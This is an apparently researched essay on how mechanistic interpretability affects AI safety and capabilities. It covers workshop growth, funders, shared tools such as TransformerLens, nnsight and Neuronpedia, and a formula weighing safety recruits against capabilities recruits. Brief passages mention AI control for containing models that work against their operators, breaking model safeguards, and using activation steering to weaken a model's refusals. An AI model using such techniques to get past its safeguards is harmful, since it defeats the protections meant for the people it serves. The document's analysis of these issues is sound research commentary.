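The field has grown despite this scepticism. The first academic workshop on mechanistic interpretability was held in 2024 at ICML, a major machine learning conference. One of its organisers, in *mechanistic interpretability workshop happening at icml 2024*, called this a "lagging indicator" of the field's growing legitimacy. A second workshop, at NeurIPS, another major conference, drew over 600 people in December 2025. The third was one of 44 workshops chosen from 247 proposals by ICML (2026).

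*An analysis of AI-generated content at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop* (Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee, 2026) reports that submissions to these workshops rose from 143 to 320 and then to 801. BlackboxNLP (2025), the older community's workshop, received 99. Interpretability has also become more prominent in language processing as a whole. ACL's *Main Conference* page lists "Explainability of NLP Models" as the special theme for 2026.

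The figure of 801 overstates the growth in serious research. Arditi and colleagues, who chaired the programme, read hundreds of abstracts and often could not tell what one was claiming even after three attempts. They ran every submission through a detector for AI-written text and found much more of it than in earlier years, especially in papers with a single author. Such papers rose from about 9% of submissions in 2024 to 24% in 2026. Without them, submissions still grew nearly fivefold, from about 130 to about 610. Some of the remaining papers will be AI-written too, but only a very large number of them could account for that increase. The growth may also have little to do with interpretability in particular, since the major AI conferences have been growing roughly exponentially as well.

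Many weak papers could damage the reputation the workshops were meant to build. The organisers' screening seems to have protected the top of the programme, because the detector flagged little or no text in over 90% of the spotlight papers. BlackboxNLP has added a special track for 2026 on whether interpretability results are reliable and reproducible. This should help with sceptics, although it also suggests that its organisers think the problem is serious.

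People at the workshops were not especially confident either. In *My Trip to NeurIPS 2025*, Boris the Brave (2025) describes a day at the second workshop, soon after Google DeepMind's team had announced that it was giving up on full reverse-engineering. The main talks were about the field's difficulties or ways past them, and he did not find the picture very uplifting. He also said that AI safety, like other niche interests, was easier to find at workshops and side events than in the main conference.

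The workshops do at least present safety as a reason for the research. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's proposal for the third one, *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, says that not understanding neural networks causes serious problems for safety and for science. Hundreds of researchers who might never attend an event on AI takeover will have come across the subject of safety this way. It is harder to say whether this makes them respect other safety research. Interpretability's share of safety papers has fallen since 2020, so other safety topics have been growing faster. This could be because interpretability made researchers more receptive to those topics, or because researchers became more worried as models improved.

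### Governments and funders

The field has also gained official recognition. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has a section on investing in interpretability, control and robustness, and recommends that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, lead a programme to develop all three. The same month, the UK AI Security Institute announced its Alignment Project, a £15 million research fund supported by governments, companies and charities. Interpretability is one of many subjects it covers, along with cryptography and game theory.

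The American plan is the better evidence that interpretability can win support where safety alone might not. Five months before it came out, Vice-President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that he was not there to talk about AI safety. The administration nevertheless endorsed interpretability, along with AI control, which began as a way of containing models that work against their operators. But the plan's argument is that unpredictable models are hard to use in defence and other settings where lives are at stake, so an official persuaded by it would want to understand AI partly in order to use more of it. The plan's recommendation also does not guarantee funding.

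In the British case, the causation probably runs the other way. The government set up the institute because it was already concerned about the risks of advanced AI, so it would likely have funded alignment research even without any interpretability results. The effective altruist charities that funded so much mechanistic interpretability also cared about AI risk first and chose interpretability as one way to reduce it. Their funding and the government's are not evidence that interpretability brings new money to safety, and some of that money might otherwise have gone to another safety topic. A funder that began with interpretability and later paid for other kinds of safety work would be better evidence.

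### Prestige from capabilities researchers

During the 2023 argument over whether to publish interpretability research, one critic objected to seeking prestige at all. Much of that prestige would have to come from people who work on capabilities, and they would presumably give the most credit to whatever sped up their own work. A doctoral student who wants a job would notice which papers win praise and choose a topic accordingly. Over time the field could drift toward capabilities without anyone leaving it, so a survey of people's jobs would not show the change.

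The advice interpretability researchers now get is consistent with this. Potts wants more concrete wins in improving models. Mosbach and colleagues ask for work that people can act on, and their examples include making models fairer but also more efficient. Both are trying to help the field, and a result nobody can use does little for safety either. Still, a researcher who followed all this advice would probably do more for capabilities than one who ignored it.

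The sceptics Potts describes do not respect interpretability, largely because they think it has not improved models. The field has still become popular, so until recently most of its standing must have come from something else, such as scientific curiosity or interest in bias. Safety-minded funders and fellowship mentors also award money and places, and they value different things from conference reviewers. Their influence led some language-processing researchers to rename their work.

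The academic at Melbourne who wanted to recruit colleagues had another answer, that those colleagues would otherwise publish capabilities papers, so even dual-use interpretability would be an improvement. That works for someone who moves over from capabilities, but not for a researcher who would have studied deception and picks a more marketable topic to impress a hiring committee. The objection is therefore most serious for young safety researchers who want academic careers, and probably least serious for established professors who take up interpretability out of interest.

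### Lending companies credit

Research can also improve the reputation of whoever pays for it. In 2023 Segerie called part of safety research "safety washing", meaning that it served to legitimise capabilities research at the large companies. He presented this as a feeling and said it was not entirely specific to interpretability. He also quoted a post on the closure of the Lightcone offices, a workspace used by many AI safety researchers. The post's author believed that a substantial fraction of alignment researchers were mainly trying to make alignment look legitimate.

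Interpretability may be especially suited to this because its results are often beautiful, and a picture of a model's inner workings can easily make people think that somebody understands the model. Segerie recalled spending five hours on the mathematics of induction heads and then overestimating how much he understood. He also thought the AI safety community judged interpretability too generously. Researchers had recently found ways to break the safeguards of leading models without interpreting their internals, and he suspected that this would have caused far more excitement if it had come from interpretability.

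The impression does harm only if it changes what somebody does. A regulator might ask fewer questions of a company with a famous interpretability team, or the public might put less pressure on it to slow down. Segerie did not point to a case of either. An engineer might also join the company because of the team, but an estimate should count that effect only once, under recruitment.

Interpretability researchers have also done a fair amount to counter any false reassurance. Google DeepMind's team publicly gave up its most ambitious goal. Potts wrote that if his own livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely in the near term on large teams trying to make it misbehave, and treat interpretability as a long-term investment. The US plan justifies spending on interpretability on the grounds that nobody understands frontier models well. That message does little to make the companies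 look safe, and Segerie himself thought it was the most useful one for outreach.

Anthropic is the obvious company to test the charge on, because it has made interpretability central to its public case for itself. But its public warnings, its published policies and its founders' departure from OpenAI have probably also helped its reputation for safety, and there is no good way to tell how much of that reputation would remain without interpretability.

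## Shared software and teaching material

Most of the software and lessons that a newcomer to interpretability needs are now free. Neel Nanda wrote one of the main tools, TransformerLens, in 2022, after leaving Anthropic's interpretability team to do independent research. In a note published with TransformerLens, he recalls plenty of free software for using and training language models but very little for studying how they worked inside. Anthropic had a good in-house tool called Garcon, which heavily inspired his library. He wanted people to be able to enter the field without working at a company that had such tools.

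### What the main tools do

As a model processes text, it computes many intermediate values, called activations. TransformerLens records these and lets researchers change them while the model runs. It now works with more than 9,000 models whose parameters anyone can download. nnsight does a similar job for any network written in PyTorch, a standard library for building neural networks, and can run experiments on someone else's computers. SAELens trains and analyses sparse autoencoders, the technique that disappointed Google DeepMind's team. *SAE Lens* states that many of the project's contributors want to protect humanity from the risks of AI.

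Neuronpedia is a website with free tools that need no setup and no GPU (the kind of chip that runs large models), according to its *Introduction*. Visitors can look up what a feature inside a model responds to, or strengthen the feature and see how the model's answers change. Lin (2025), in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, explains that it began in 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2, a small model. For a while it was also a video game whose players submitted over 10,000 explanations of neurons, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's. By October 2026, Neuronpedia held more than five terabytes of data, including releases from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Alibaba.

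Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) released software that draws attribution graphs, which are diagrams of some of the steps a model took to reach an answer. Members of Anthropic's fellowship programme led the project, and Neuronpedia hosts a browser version.

### One experiment, with and without a library

Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) give an example of the work a library saves in *NNsight and NDIF*. They give an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama model the prompt "The truth is the". Setting three neurons in a middle layer to a high value makes the model produce "lie" where it would have produced "truth".

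In plain PyTorch, the researcher writes a separate function that changes the three values and attaches it to the right part of the model as a "hook", which PyTorch runs whenever data arrives there. The researcher then converts the prompt into numbers, runs the model and removes the hook. If they forget to remove it, the edit stays in place for their next experiment. With nnsight, the researcher opens a block of code for the prompt, sets the three values inside it and saves the output, which takes three lines instead of six.

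Having to write three extra lines of code is unlikely to keep anyone out of a field. Shared software saves more when an experiment reads or changes many parts of a model, because each part needs its own hook. Comparing several models is also awkward, since each model family names its parts differently. *A unified interface for mechanistic interpretability of transformers* describes nnterp, an add-on to nnsight that gives the parts the same names across families.

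Shared software saves researchers the most work on models too big for one machine. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues give the example of a 530-billion-parameter model, which needs about a terabyte of GPU memory. A researcher would normally have to split it across many chips and adapt the experiment to the split model. An nnsight user can instead change one setting and send the experiment to the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which keeps large models running for many researchers to share.

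This kind of difficulty seems to have affected what people study. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues sampled 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6% of those published since February 2023 used models that scored under 40% on a multiple-choice test where guessing would get about 25%. Much better models were already free to download.

AI agents have since made starting even easier. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) write in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that getting started on research often takes "a few dollars and a well-crafted prompt". They describe Zach Goldfine, who was still learning from the material of ARENA, the programming course for safety researchers. Goldfine built a system for replicating interpretability papers with coding agents, and used it to draft a replication of an Anthropic paper across six open models. The makers of nnsight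 now supply instructions for coding agents. But an agent can write hooks by itself, so a library probably saves less work than it did in 2022.

### How many people use them

Download counts have risen quickly. The 2024 and 2025 figures below come from Ecosyste.ms' *nnsight*, *sae-lens* and *pypi.org "sparse-autoencoders" keyword* pages. The 2026 figures are weekly counts from DepScope's *transformer-lens*, *sae-lens* and *nnsight* pages, converted to monthly ones.

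| Library | Downloads a month, mid-2024 | April 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAELens | 2,577 | 16,800 | about 79,000 |
| nnsight | 2,970 | no figure | about 29,000 |
| TransformerLens | no figure | no figure | about 84,000 |

One person can account for many of these downloads. An online notebook may download a library again every time someone opens it, and automated tests download it too. Installing SAELens also installs TransformerLens, so most of the TransformerLens downloads could come from people who wanted SAELens. If the only users were full-time interpretability researchers, whom Eric Ho put at fewer than 150, each would have been downloading SAELens about 120 times a week on average. Students, hobbyists and engineers must account for some of the other downloads, and automated systems for many of them.

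Bookmarks on GitHub, where programmers share code, are a slightly better guide to the number of people. Bookmarks for nnsight rose nearly sixfold, from 155 in mid-2024 to 891 on NDIF's GitHub page in April 2026, while downloads rose tenfold. Nobody seems to publish a count of people who work through the free tutorials.

Nobody seems to have systematically sorted the papers that use these tools by purpose. NDIF lists 32 papers that used its services. Its developers have also written a program that finds papers citing or using nnsight, which would be a good place to start.

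Two small samples, roughly sorted, are mostly general science. The notes published with TransformerLens list eight pieces of research that used it. Judging by their titles, five study how particular models work, such as one trained on Othello, and three propose new interpretability methods. None is mainly about fixing a safety problem or making a model more capable. But Nanda wrote or co-wrote five of the eight, and all date from around 2023, so they may not resemble what people do with the library now. Neuronpedia's list of about 35 releases is more recent. Two titles suggest a safety purpose, one about misaligned personas and one about keeping a model's character stable, and none suggests a capabilities purpose. Nearly all the other releases provide material for studying a model, which people could use for safety or capabilities work.

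Even a thorough sorting of papers by purpose would miss many of the tools' effects, because a paper's purpose doesn't determine how others use it. Research on induction heads, for example, informed the design of H3. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists both monitoring models for dangerous behaviour and improving how they are trained among the field's goals. A study of the tools' effects would also have to follow later papers that cite the ones it sorted.

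### Is a six-month speed-up worth it?

During the 2023 debate over publishing interpretability research, one participant quoted an argument for open tools whose author accepted that they might help capabilities. The author thought that people underestimate the downsides of secrecy because they expect one clean insight to solve interpretability. If that were true, a small trusted group could work in private without losing much. The author expected interpretability to improve more the way cars did, through thousands of small changes by people who used the technology. PyTorch also got better because huge numbers of users complained, corrected the documentation and rewrote parts of the code.

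The author then compared two possible worlds five years later, and preferred the one in which interpretability tools have put capabilities six months further ahead but everyone can look inside their models fairly easily, and does. In the other, capabilities are six months less advanced and nobody has the tools.

Six months in five years is a speed-up of 10%. Another participant in the same debate guessed that a 10% change in the speed of capabilities could change the chance of human extinction by 0.1 to 1 percentage point, depending on how dangerous one thinks AI is. If so, the tools would have to reduce the chance of extinction by at least that much to make up for bringing capabilities forward by six months. Lin wrote that Neuronpedia would be worthwhile if it made a good outcome even 0.01% more likely. If he meant percentage points, that gain would make up for a speed-up of between 2 and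 18 days. Lin was making a point about how much is at stake, not estimating Neuronpedia's effect. Still, the comparison shows that a small chance of doing good isn't enough if the tools also speed up capabilities noticeably.

To reduce the danger that much, the tools have to affect the most capable models. Outsiders can't inspect Claude or GPT-6 because their parameters are secret, and Anthropic had Garcon before TransformerLens existed. So open tools must help mostly by letting outsiders develop methods that the companies then adopt. Ideas and software do move between companies and outsiders. Lin and colleagues report that researchers at Meta extended the circuit-tracing software and that OpenAI worked with Neuronpedia on a display for one of its experimental models.

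Inspection also has to reveal dangerous faults that ordinary testing would miss. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field from November, that it is still unclear whether current methods are good enough for this. Someone then has to fix the faults. In the world the 2023 author preferred, people look inside their models to improve them, which could mean making them safer or just making them sell better. A participant in the debate also objected that engineers who understand every component of an advanced AI may still not understand the AI as a whole.

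The six-month figure was hypothetical, and the tools have probably brought capabilities forward by much less so far, since even the H3 design seems to have had little lasting effect. Academics would probably have built something like TransformerLens eventually, since a group based mainly at Northeastern University built nnsight for scientific research on large models. If the existing tools have brought capabilities forward by a few days, even a small safety benefit would make them worthwhile.

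The case for publishing is weakest for a tool that works extremely well. One participant imagined software that could explain an entire network in plain language, and asked whether its makers should publish it. Even a strong supporter of publishing found this unclear. The main reason to publish is to speed up interpretability, but this software would already have done most of that work, and it could be enormously useful for improving capabilities. Open tools can also help people do deliberate harm, a risk included in Barez and colleagues' survey. Someone who can make a model produce "lie" instead of "truth" may be able to weaken its refusals in a similar way. Developers can't take software back once people have copied it, so they have more reason to hesitate over a powerful new tool than over an update to TransformerLens.

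### Did Olah's explanations help capabilities researchers?

Teaching can affect capabilities even if nobody uses the software or the research findings. In the 2023 debate, one participant argued that Chris Olah's articles were among the most common readings in machine learning courses, so people evidently thought reading them made students better engineers. The participant also said that anyone trying to build advanced AI as fast as possible would want to hire Olah.

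A sceptic replied that most courses don't try to produce good engineers. In the sceptic's view, teachers choose Olah's articles because they are interesting and well presented, just as they teach proofs that a training algorithm is correct even though few engineers need them. The sceptic thought engineers would recommend reading about debugging, dealing with computers and using software libraries.

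The sceptic and the other participant discussed a bet on a survey that would ask good machine learning engineers what they would recommend to someone who wanted to become one. The sceptic offered even odds that none of Olah's interpretability articles would be among the ten most popular answers, but thought the true odds were about four to one, which gives Olah about a 20% chance of making the list. The other participant wanted odds of two to one to take the opposite side, which implies a chance of at least a third but apparently less than a half. They disagreed less than their arguments suggested, and there is no sign that anyone ran the survey.

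Another participant asked which articles were supposed to have helped. The participant said that Olah's work on image models had not improved those models, and that his explanations of recurrent networks mattered less once transformers replaced those networks. The remaining article explained backpropagation, the method for working out how to adjust a network's parameters, but a public Stanford course had a similar explanation. The first participant answered that the general ideas carry over. People who discuss how language models build complex concepts out of simple ones often borrow the language of Olah's work on images.

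Olah's backpropagation article explains how networks train, not what a trained network has learned. Any help it gave engineers came from his talent for teaching, and he could have written it without doing any interpretability research, so an estimate of interpretability's effect should leave it out.

The argument resumed in 2024 in the comments on the post comparing interpretability to the space race. One commenter compared Olah's influence to that of *Linear Algebra Done Right*, a popular mathematics textbook. The commenter was confident that the textbook had helped AI advance because many of the field's best contributors learned from it, even though nobody can name an advance that came from it.

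A researcher in the thread replied that benefits this diffuse are very hard to attribute to anything. They also don't explain well why companies fund interpretability, since companies tend to neglect work that helps everyone a little. The researcher had the impression that the most important intuitions behind capabilities had come from outside interpretability, but couldn't discuss the details. They asked for an example of interpretability work that had changed those intuitions a lot, and the conversation moved on to how far ahead company leaders think.

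The sceptics seem to have the stronger case, at least for frontier models, because their opponents offered only general ideas in two debates and never named an example. Still, an engineer may not remember where an intuition came from, so the effect could be real and leave no evidence. Any such effect would also apply to safety. The same articles drew Nanda into interpretability, and he is much easier to identify than an engineer who made slightly better decisions after reading one.

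### What newcomers learn

A fellowship can take only as many people as it has mentors for, but anyone can use a free software library. Some users will come from outside AI, as Olah hoped in 2019. For example, Michael Kenney, whose background is in physical science and machine learning, borrowed a method from systems biology to look for recurring patterns in attribution graphs. *NDIF*, a 2026 abstract for neuroscientists, presents language models as systems they can study in ways not yet possible with a whole brain. Such users may never apply to a fellowship, so surveys of fellowship alumni will not show whether they later take capabilities jobs.

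How useful they would be in such a job depends on what they learned. In one ARENA tutorial, students write GPT-2 from scratch, which is good preparation for both building and studying language models. Many other free courses teach this, so ARENA probably adds few people who could not have learned it elsewhere. Its interpretability lessons, such as finding induction heads, are harder to replace but less useful to a pretraining team. The same is true of *Attribution Graphs for Dummies*, a two-part video series that Neuronpedia announced in 2025, in which researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Goodfire explain circuit tracing.

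The software may even leave its users with fewer skills that capabilities teams want. Researchers who use NDIF don't have to split a large model across many chips themselves, a task close to what a pretraining team does every day. Someone who has only used Neuronpedia in a browser has learned even less of this engineering. Easier tools therefore bring in more people but give each of them less career capital, unless they learn the engineering anyway.

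## Adding people, standing and tools to the estimate

To put people into a net-sign estimate, an analyst needs one unit for those who end up in safety work and those who end up in capabilities work. A convenient unit is the harm that one typical capabilities researcher does. The effect of interpretability's pull on careers is then

$$N_{\text{people}} = w(qS_1 - S_0) - (C_1 - C_0)$$

Here $S$ and $C$ are the numbers of people in safety and capabilities work, rather than amounts of risk, as in the direct account. The subscripts 1 and 0 still mean with and without interpretability. The weight $w$ is the value of a safety researcher relative to the harm of a capabilities researcher, so at $w = 5$ one safety researcher offsets the harm of five capabilities researchers. The letter $q$, which earlier stood for a share of recruits, is now the value of interpretability relative to other safety work.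 It multiplies only $S_1$, because the people in $S_0$ would be doing other safety work.

The table applies this to three invented groups of 100 recruits. The numbers are illustrative and deliberately pessimistic. In each group, 20 to 35 recruits end up in capabilities, compared with roughly 1% to 10% of fellowship alumni in published figures. Recruits not counted in either column work in neither area.

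| What the 100 would otherwise have done | In safety, without → with | In capabilities, without → with | Net effect | Positive when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly capabilities work | 0 → 50 | 70 → 35 | $50wq + 35$ | always |
| Work outside AI | 0 → 50 | 0 → 25 | $50wq - 25$ | $wq$ is above 0.5 |
| Mostly other safety work | 70 → 70 | 10 → 20 | $70w(q - 1) - 10$ | $q$ is above $1 + 1/(7w)$ |

Recruiting people who would otherwise have worked on capabilities is good at any positive $w$, even though a third of them still end up there. Recruiting from outside AI puts 50 people in safety and 25 in capabilities, so it is good as long as each safety researcher does more than half as much good as a capabilities researcher does harm.

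Among people who were already headed for safety, however, interpretability adds nobody to safety and sends ten more people to capabilities, so its net effect is positive only if it is more valuable than the work it replaces. At $w = 5$, this requires $q$ above 1.03. If interpretability is 10% less valuable than other safety work, the group's net effect is −45.

Real recruits come from a mixture of sources. Suppose that of every 100, 10 were bound for capabilities, 20 were outside AI and 70 were already headed for safety. At $w = 5$, the total is zero when $q$ is about 0.79. Doubling $w$ to 10 lowers that break-even point only to 0.78, and raising it to 100 lowers it to 0.77. The mixture matters more. If 90 of the 100 were already headed for safety and the rest came equally from the other two sources, the break-even point at $w = 5$ would be 0.95. With either mixture, the total is positive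 if interpretability is about as good as other safety work and negative if it is half as good.

### How much a safety researcher is worth

The only published values for $w$ seem to come from people at MATS, and none was measured. Ryan Kidd gave the first, an estimate of 5 to 10, in 2023. MATS added that even if a cohort produced one to five typical capabilities researchers, which it thought very unlikely, the other fellows would probably do far more good. At $w = 5$, one additional safety researcher would offset five capabilities researchers, the worst of those cases. Someone from MATS has since suggested that $w$ is closer to 100, though they did not think 10 was crazy.

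Kidd's point about image generation concerned the median capabilities researcher, but total harm depends on the average, which includes the few people who push the frontier forward. If the average capabilities researcher did ten times as much harm as the median one, and the average safety researcher did three times as much good as the median one, a $w$ of 5 for medians would fall to 1.5 for averages.

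Former interpretability researchers may not be typical of capabilities researchers either. They have experience with language models, and the pretraining jobs that two MATS alumni took are very different from image generation. For people like them, the right $w$ is probably lower than Kidd's, though recruits from outside AI would still have a positive effect at $w = 1.5$ if $q$ were above a third.

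### One exceptional researcher

One very influential person can change the result for a whole group. In the earlier example of 100 recruits from outside AI, if $wq$ is 5, the 50 who work in safety offset the work of 250 median capabilities researchers. The 25 who work in capabilities reduce that margin to 225 if each is a median researcher. If one of them instead did as much for capabilities as 226 median researchers, the total would be zero.

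Capabilities work does offer that kind of leverage. Anthropic has called better algorithms and architectures "compute multipliers" because they let a company get more from the same training computation (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). A multiplier applies to everything a company trains, so its effect grows with the company's budget and depends little on how many hours its inventor worked.

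The risk counts even if nobody has identified such a person. If each of the 25 in capabilities had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being worth 10,000 median researchers, the expected harm would rise by about 250 and the total would turn negative. But giving the 50 in safety the same odds would add about 2,500 to the expected benefit, so exceptional people make the total negative only if capabilities has more of them or more extreme ones.

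It may well have. A company can put a better training method into its next model within months, while a safety researcher with a good idea may have to persuade several companies to accept some drawback. But so many people are looking for compute multipliers that somebody else would probably have found most of them soon afterwards. The estimate should therefore count only how much sooner an exceptional capabilities researcher made a discovery than someone else would have.

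### The ratio argument

A popular defence of training programmes avoids choosing $w$. One forum commenter imagined a world with 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, a ratio of 10 to 1. A programme then adds 500 people to each group, a split the commenter considered very pessimistic, and the ratio still improves to 10,500 to 1,500, or 7 to 1.

The arithmetic is right, but the ratio can improve while the outcome gets worse. Suppose the programme had sent 500 people into capabilities and only 60 into safety. The ratio would still improve slightly, from 10 to about 9.9. If each researcher contributes the same amount however many colleagues they have, and $w$ is 5, the 60 safety researchers offset only 300 of the 500 capabilities researchers, and the programme does net harm equal to the work of the other 200.

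The argument works if returns are proportional, meaning that 10% more researchers have the same effect in a small field as in a large one. Using logarithms, a common way to write this, the safety field gains $\ln(1{,}500/1{,}000) = 0.405$ and the capabilities field gains $\ln(10{,}500/10{,}000) = 0.049$. The programme is then harmful only if proportional growth in capabilities matters more than 8.3 times as much as the same growth in safety.

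Proportional returns also imply a value for $w$. If growth in the two fields matters equally, one person's contribution is inversely proportional to the size of their field, so a safety researcher is worth ten capabilities researchers at the start and seven after the 1,000 recruits join. Kidd's range of 5 to 10 roughly matches these values, and one of Kidd's two reasons for it was that safety had more easy problems left. The ratio argument and Kidd's weight are therefore largely the same idea, so neither is independent evidence for the other.

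Thinking in proportions has some support on the capabilities side. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) describes how forecasters commonly estimate diminishing returns in AI research by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. Safety has no comparable measure of progress. If it depends on solving a few hard problems by a deadline, growing the field by half could do almost nothing or be just enough.

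Another commenter suspected that some alignment work makes today's models behave well without helping to align far more capable ones, and that such work mostly speeds up capabilities. Counting half of the programme's 500 safety recruits as capabilities recruits gives a capabilities-to-safety ratio of 8.6 to 1, which is still an improvement on 10 to 1. But capabilities growth would then have to matter only 3.1 times as much as safety growth to make the programme harmful.

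Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose a definition of capabilities work for limiting the computing power that companies spend on it. They say the boundaries are too fuzzy to classify everything by its true effect, and they would rather label harmless work as capabilities than miss work that speeds up AI. That preference makes sense for a rule that companies will try to get around, but in an estimate of interpretability's net effect it would exaggerate the number of researchers lost to capabilities.

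### If faster capabilities are not a harm

Some people do not think capabilities researchers do any harm, while others accept some danger but expect it to arrive slowly. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) is sceptical that AI will improve itself in a runaway process. Anyone who shares that doubt has less reason to fear a modest speed-up, so they would estimate a smaller harm and a larger $w$, unless they also think safety research is less necessary.

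It helps to separate the two parts of $w$. Let $v$ be the good that a safety researcher does and $h$ the harm that a capabilities researcher does, so that $w = v/h$. The formula becomes

$$v(qS_1 - S_0) - h(C_1 - C_0)$$

If $h$ is zero, only the safety part remains. Recruiting outsiders is then good whenever their research has any value, and recruiting people from other safety topics is good whenever interpretability is the better topic.

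If capabilities work does more good than harm, $h$ is negative. Recruiting people who were bound for capabilities, which looked good at any $w$, now has a downside because it takes 35 people away from useful work. It is still worthwhile unless a capabilities researcher does more than about 1.4 times as much good as an interpretability researcher. Recruits from outside AI now count as a gain wherever they end up. Someone who wants faster progress and someone who fears it could both be pleased that interpretability attracts neuroscientists but disagree about whether it should attract engineers from Google.

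### The Center for AI Safety's model

In 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, commissioned the most developed published model of field-building. Its unit is the quality-adjusted research year, which is a year's work by a research scientist of average ability for the machine learning field, on a topic as relevant as robustness against inputs designed to trick an AI model. Each year of work is weighted by the kind of researcher, their ability and the topic. A programme's benefit is the expected number of quality-adjusted years with the programme, minus the expected number without it.

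This is close to the safety half of the formula. The adjustment for topic corresponds to $q$, and the adjustment for ability can give more weight to an exceptional person. Dividing by cost also allows comparisons between programmes, which the formula does not include. By the Center's estimates, a workshop on machine learning safety at NeurIPS produced 360 research years for $110,000, while an online safety course for undergraduates produced 6.4 for $330,000. The Center presented such figures as a starting point for discussion.

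The definition of benefit has no term for capabilities. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, one of the posts about the model, says that the framework covers only benefits for technical safety research. If $w$ is 5, the undergraduate course's 6.4 research years would be canceled out if the course also caused 32 additional years of capabilities work.

The omission could also affect which programmes look best. A workshop at NeurIPS reaches people who already work in machine learning, some of whom would otherwise do capabilities research. If they switch to safety, capabilities work also falls, but the model doesn't count this benefit. A course may bring people into AI for the first time, and the model doesn't subtract anything for those who then take capabilities jobs. Adding the missing term would probably widen the workshop's lead.

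The model treats research a year from now as 20% less valuable than research today, because new subfields often grow exponentially and early work can influence everyone who comes later. According to the Center, mechanistic interpretability might have had 20% more researchers by 2023 if it had begun a year earlier. At this discount rate, one year of research now is worth about six years of research done eight years from now, and a steady ten-year career is worth about 4.5 years of research today. If the same discount applies to capabilities work, the 32 years of it in the example equal about seven ten-year careers.

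That last condition matters for people who change jobs. If someone does interpretability for three years and then capabilities work for seven, $w$ has to be above 2.3 for the whole career to be worthwhile, assuming $q$ is 1 and there is no discounting. With the 20% discount on both parts, $w$ only has to be above 0.8. But the Center's reason for discounting is about small, new fields, and capabilities is neither. If the discount applies only to the safety years, $w$ has to be above 2.9.

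### Where standing and tools go

Standing affects the formula mainly by creating positions. When interpretability makes a university willing to hire someone for safety research, $S_1$ rises by one, and by one more for each student who would not otherwise have worked on safety. When it only attracts more applicants to a fellowship with a fixed number of mentors, $S_1$ hardly changes.

The same reasoning applies to people who give up other safety work. In the bottom row of the table, which has 70 safety researchers, the net effect is −80 if $q$ is 0.8 and $w$ is 5. If equally good people who would otherwise have left safety fill 16 of the jobs these researchers vacate, the net effect returns to zero. The gain is real only if the 70 took new positions in interpretability. If they displaced other applicants there, the sum must include those applicants too.

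Standing can also change $q$. Careful reviewers should make interpretability research more reliable, while choosing topics to impress capabilities researchers makes it less useful for safety. If safety researchers on other topics get jobs because interpretability made safety research respectable, they also belong in $S_1$, but at full value, since they are not doing interpretability.

Tools mostly change how much people get done. If shared software lets 50 interpretability researchers do 10% more, that equals adding five people, which is worth 25 at $w = 5$ and $q = 1$. If it also makes 1,000 capabilities researchers 1% more productive, it adds the equivalent of ten people to $C_1$. The benefit is still larger, and 2,500 capabilities researchers would have to gain 1% each to cancel it.

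The main risk in adding all this to the direct account is counting the research twice. An interpretability researcher's value comes largely from their results, which the direct account already includes. One solution is to count published results in the direct account and only future work in the people formula. The table below shows where some other effects could go.

| Effect | Where to count it | Where not to count it again |
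|---|---|---|
| A recruit's future safety research | $q$ and $S_1$ | Direct safety benefits |
| An interpretability paper that improves a model's design | Direct capabilities harm, or a lower $q$ if the paper is still to come | $C_1$ |
| A researcher who moves to pretraining | $C_1$, with one fewer in $S_1$ | A separate penalty for company hiring |
| An engineer who enters AI because of a company's safety team | $C_1$ | Standing |
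| Someone who enters the field through a free tutorial | $S_1$ or $C_1$, depending on where they end up | Tools |

The lower $q$ in the second row can matter. Suppose a year of interpretability is as useful for safety as a year of other safety work, but its results also help capabilities half as much as a year of typical capabilities research. At $w = 5$, $q$ falls from 1 to 0.9, which changes the total for people already headed for safety from −10 to −45, even if no one changes jobs.

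### When AI does more of the research

All of these calculations assume that people do the research, which is becoming less true. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic from August to October 2026. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous one, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

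To see what this does to the value of one more recruit, it helps to have a model of how research works. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests that the speed of algorithmic progress is roughly proportional to

$$L^{0.55} \times K^{0.45}$$

where $L$ is research labour and $K$ is the computing power available for experiments. Doubling the labour without more computing power makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because researchers have to wait to test their ideas. Strictly, $L$ here means people working faster, and adding more people helps less than that.

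If AI raises total labour tenfold while $K$ stays the same, the progress a new recruit adds depends on how AI does it. If it makes every researcher ten times as productive, the recruit is ten times as productive too, and adds about 3.5 times as much progress as they would have before. If AI systems instead do the work of nine additional researchers for every human one, the recruit is one more worker among many and adds only about 0.35 times as much.

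Cotra describes something closer to the case in which AI makes each person faster. She estimates, though she is very uncertain, that Anthropic's researchers now get a tenfold boost from AI, as if they had ten days for every day that passes outside. She doubts that Anthropic could have reached the same speed by hiring, no matter how many people it added. As AI systems need less direction, though, using them should become more like adding researchers than speeding up existing ones, and each human capabilities researcher would then matter less.

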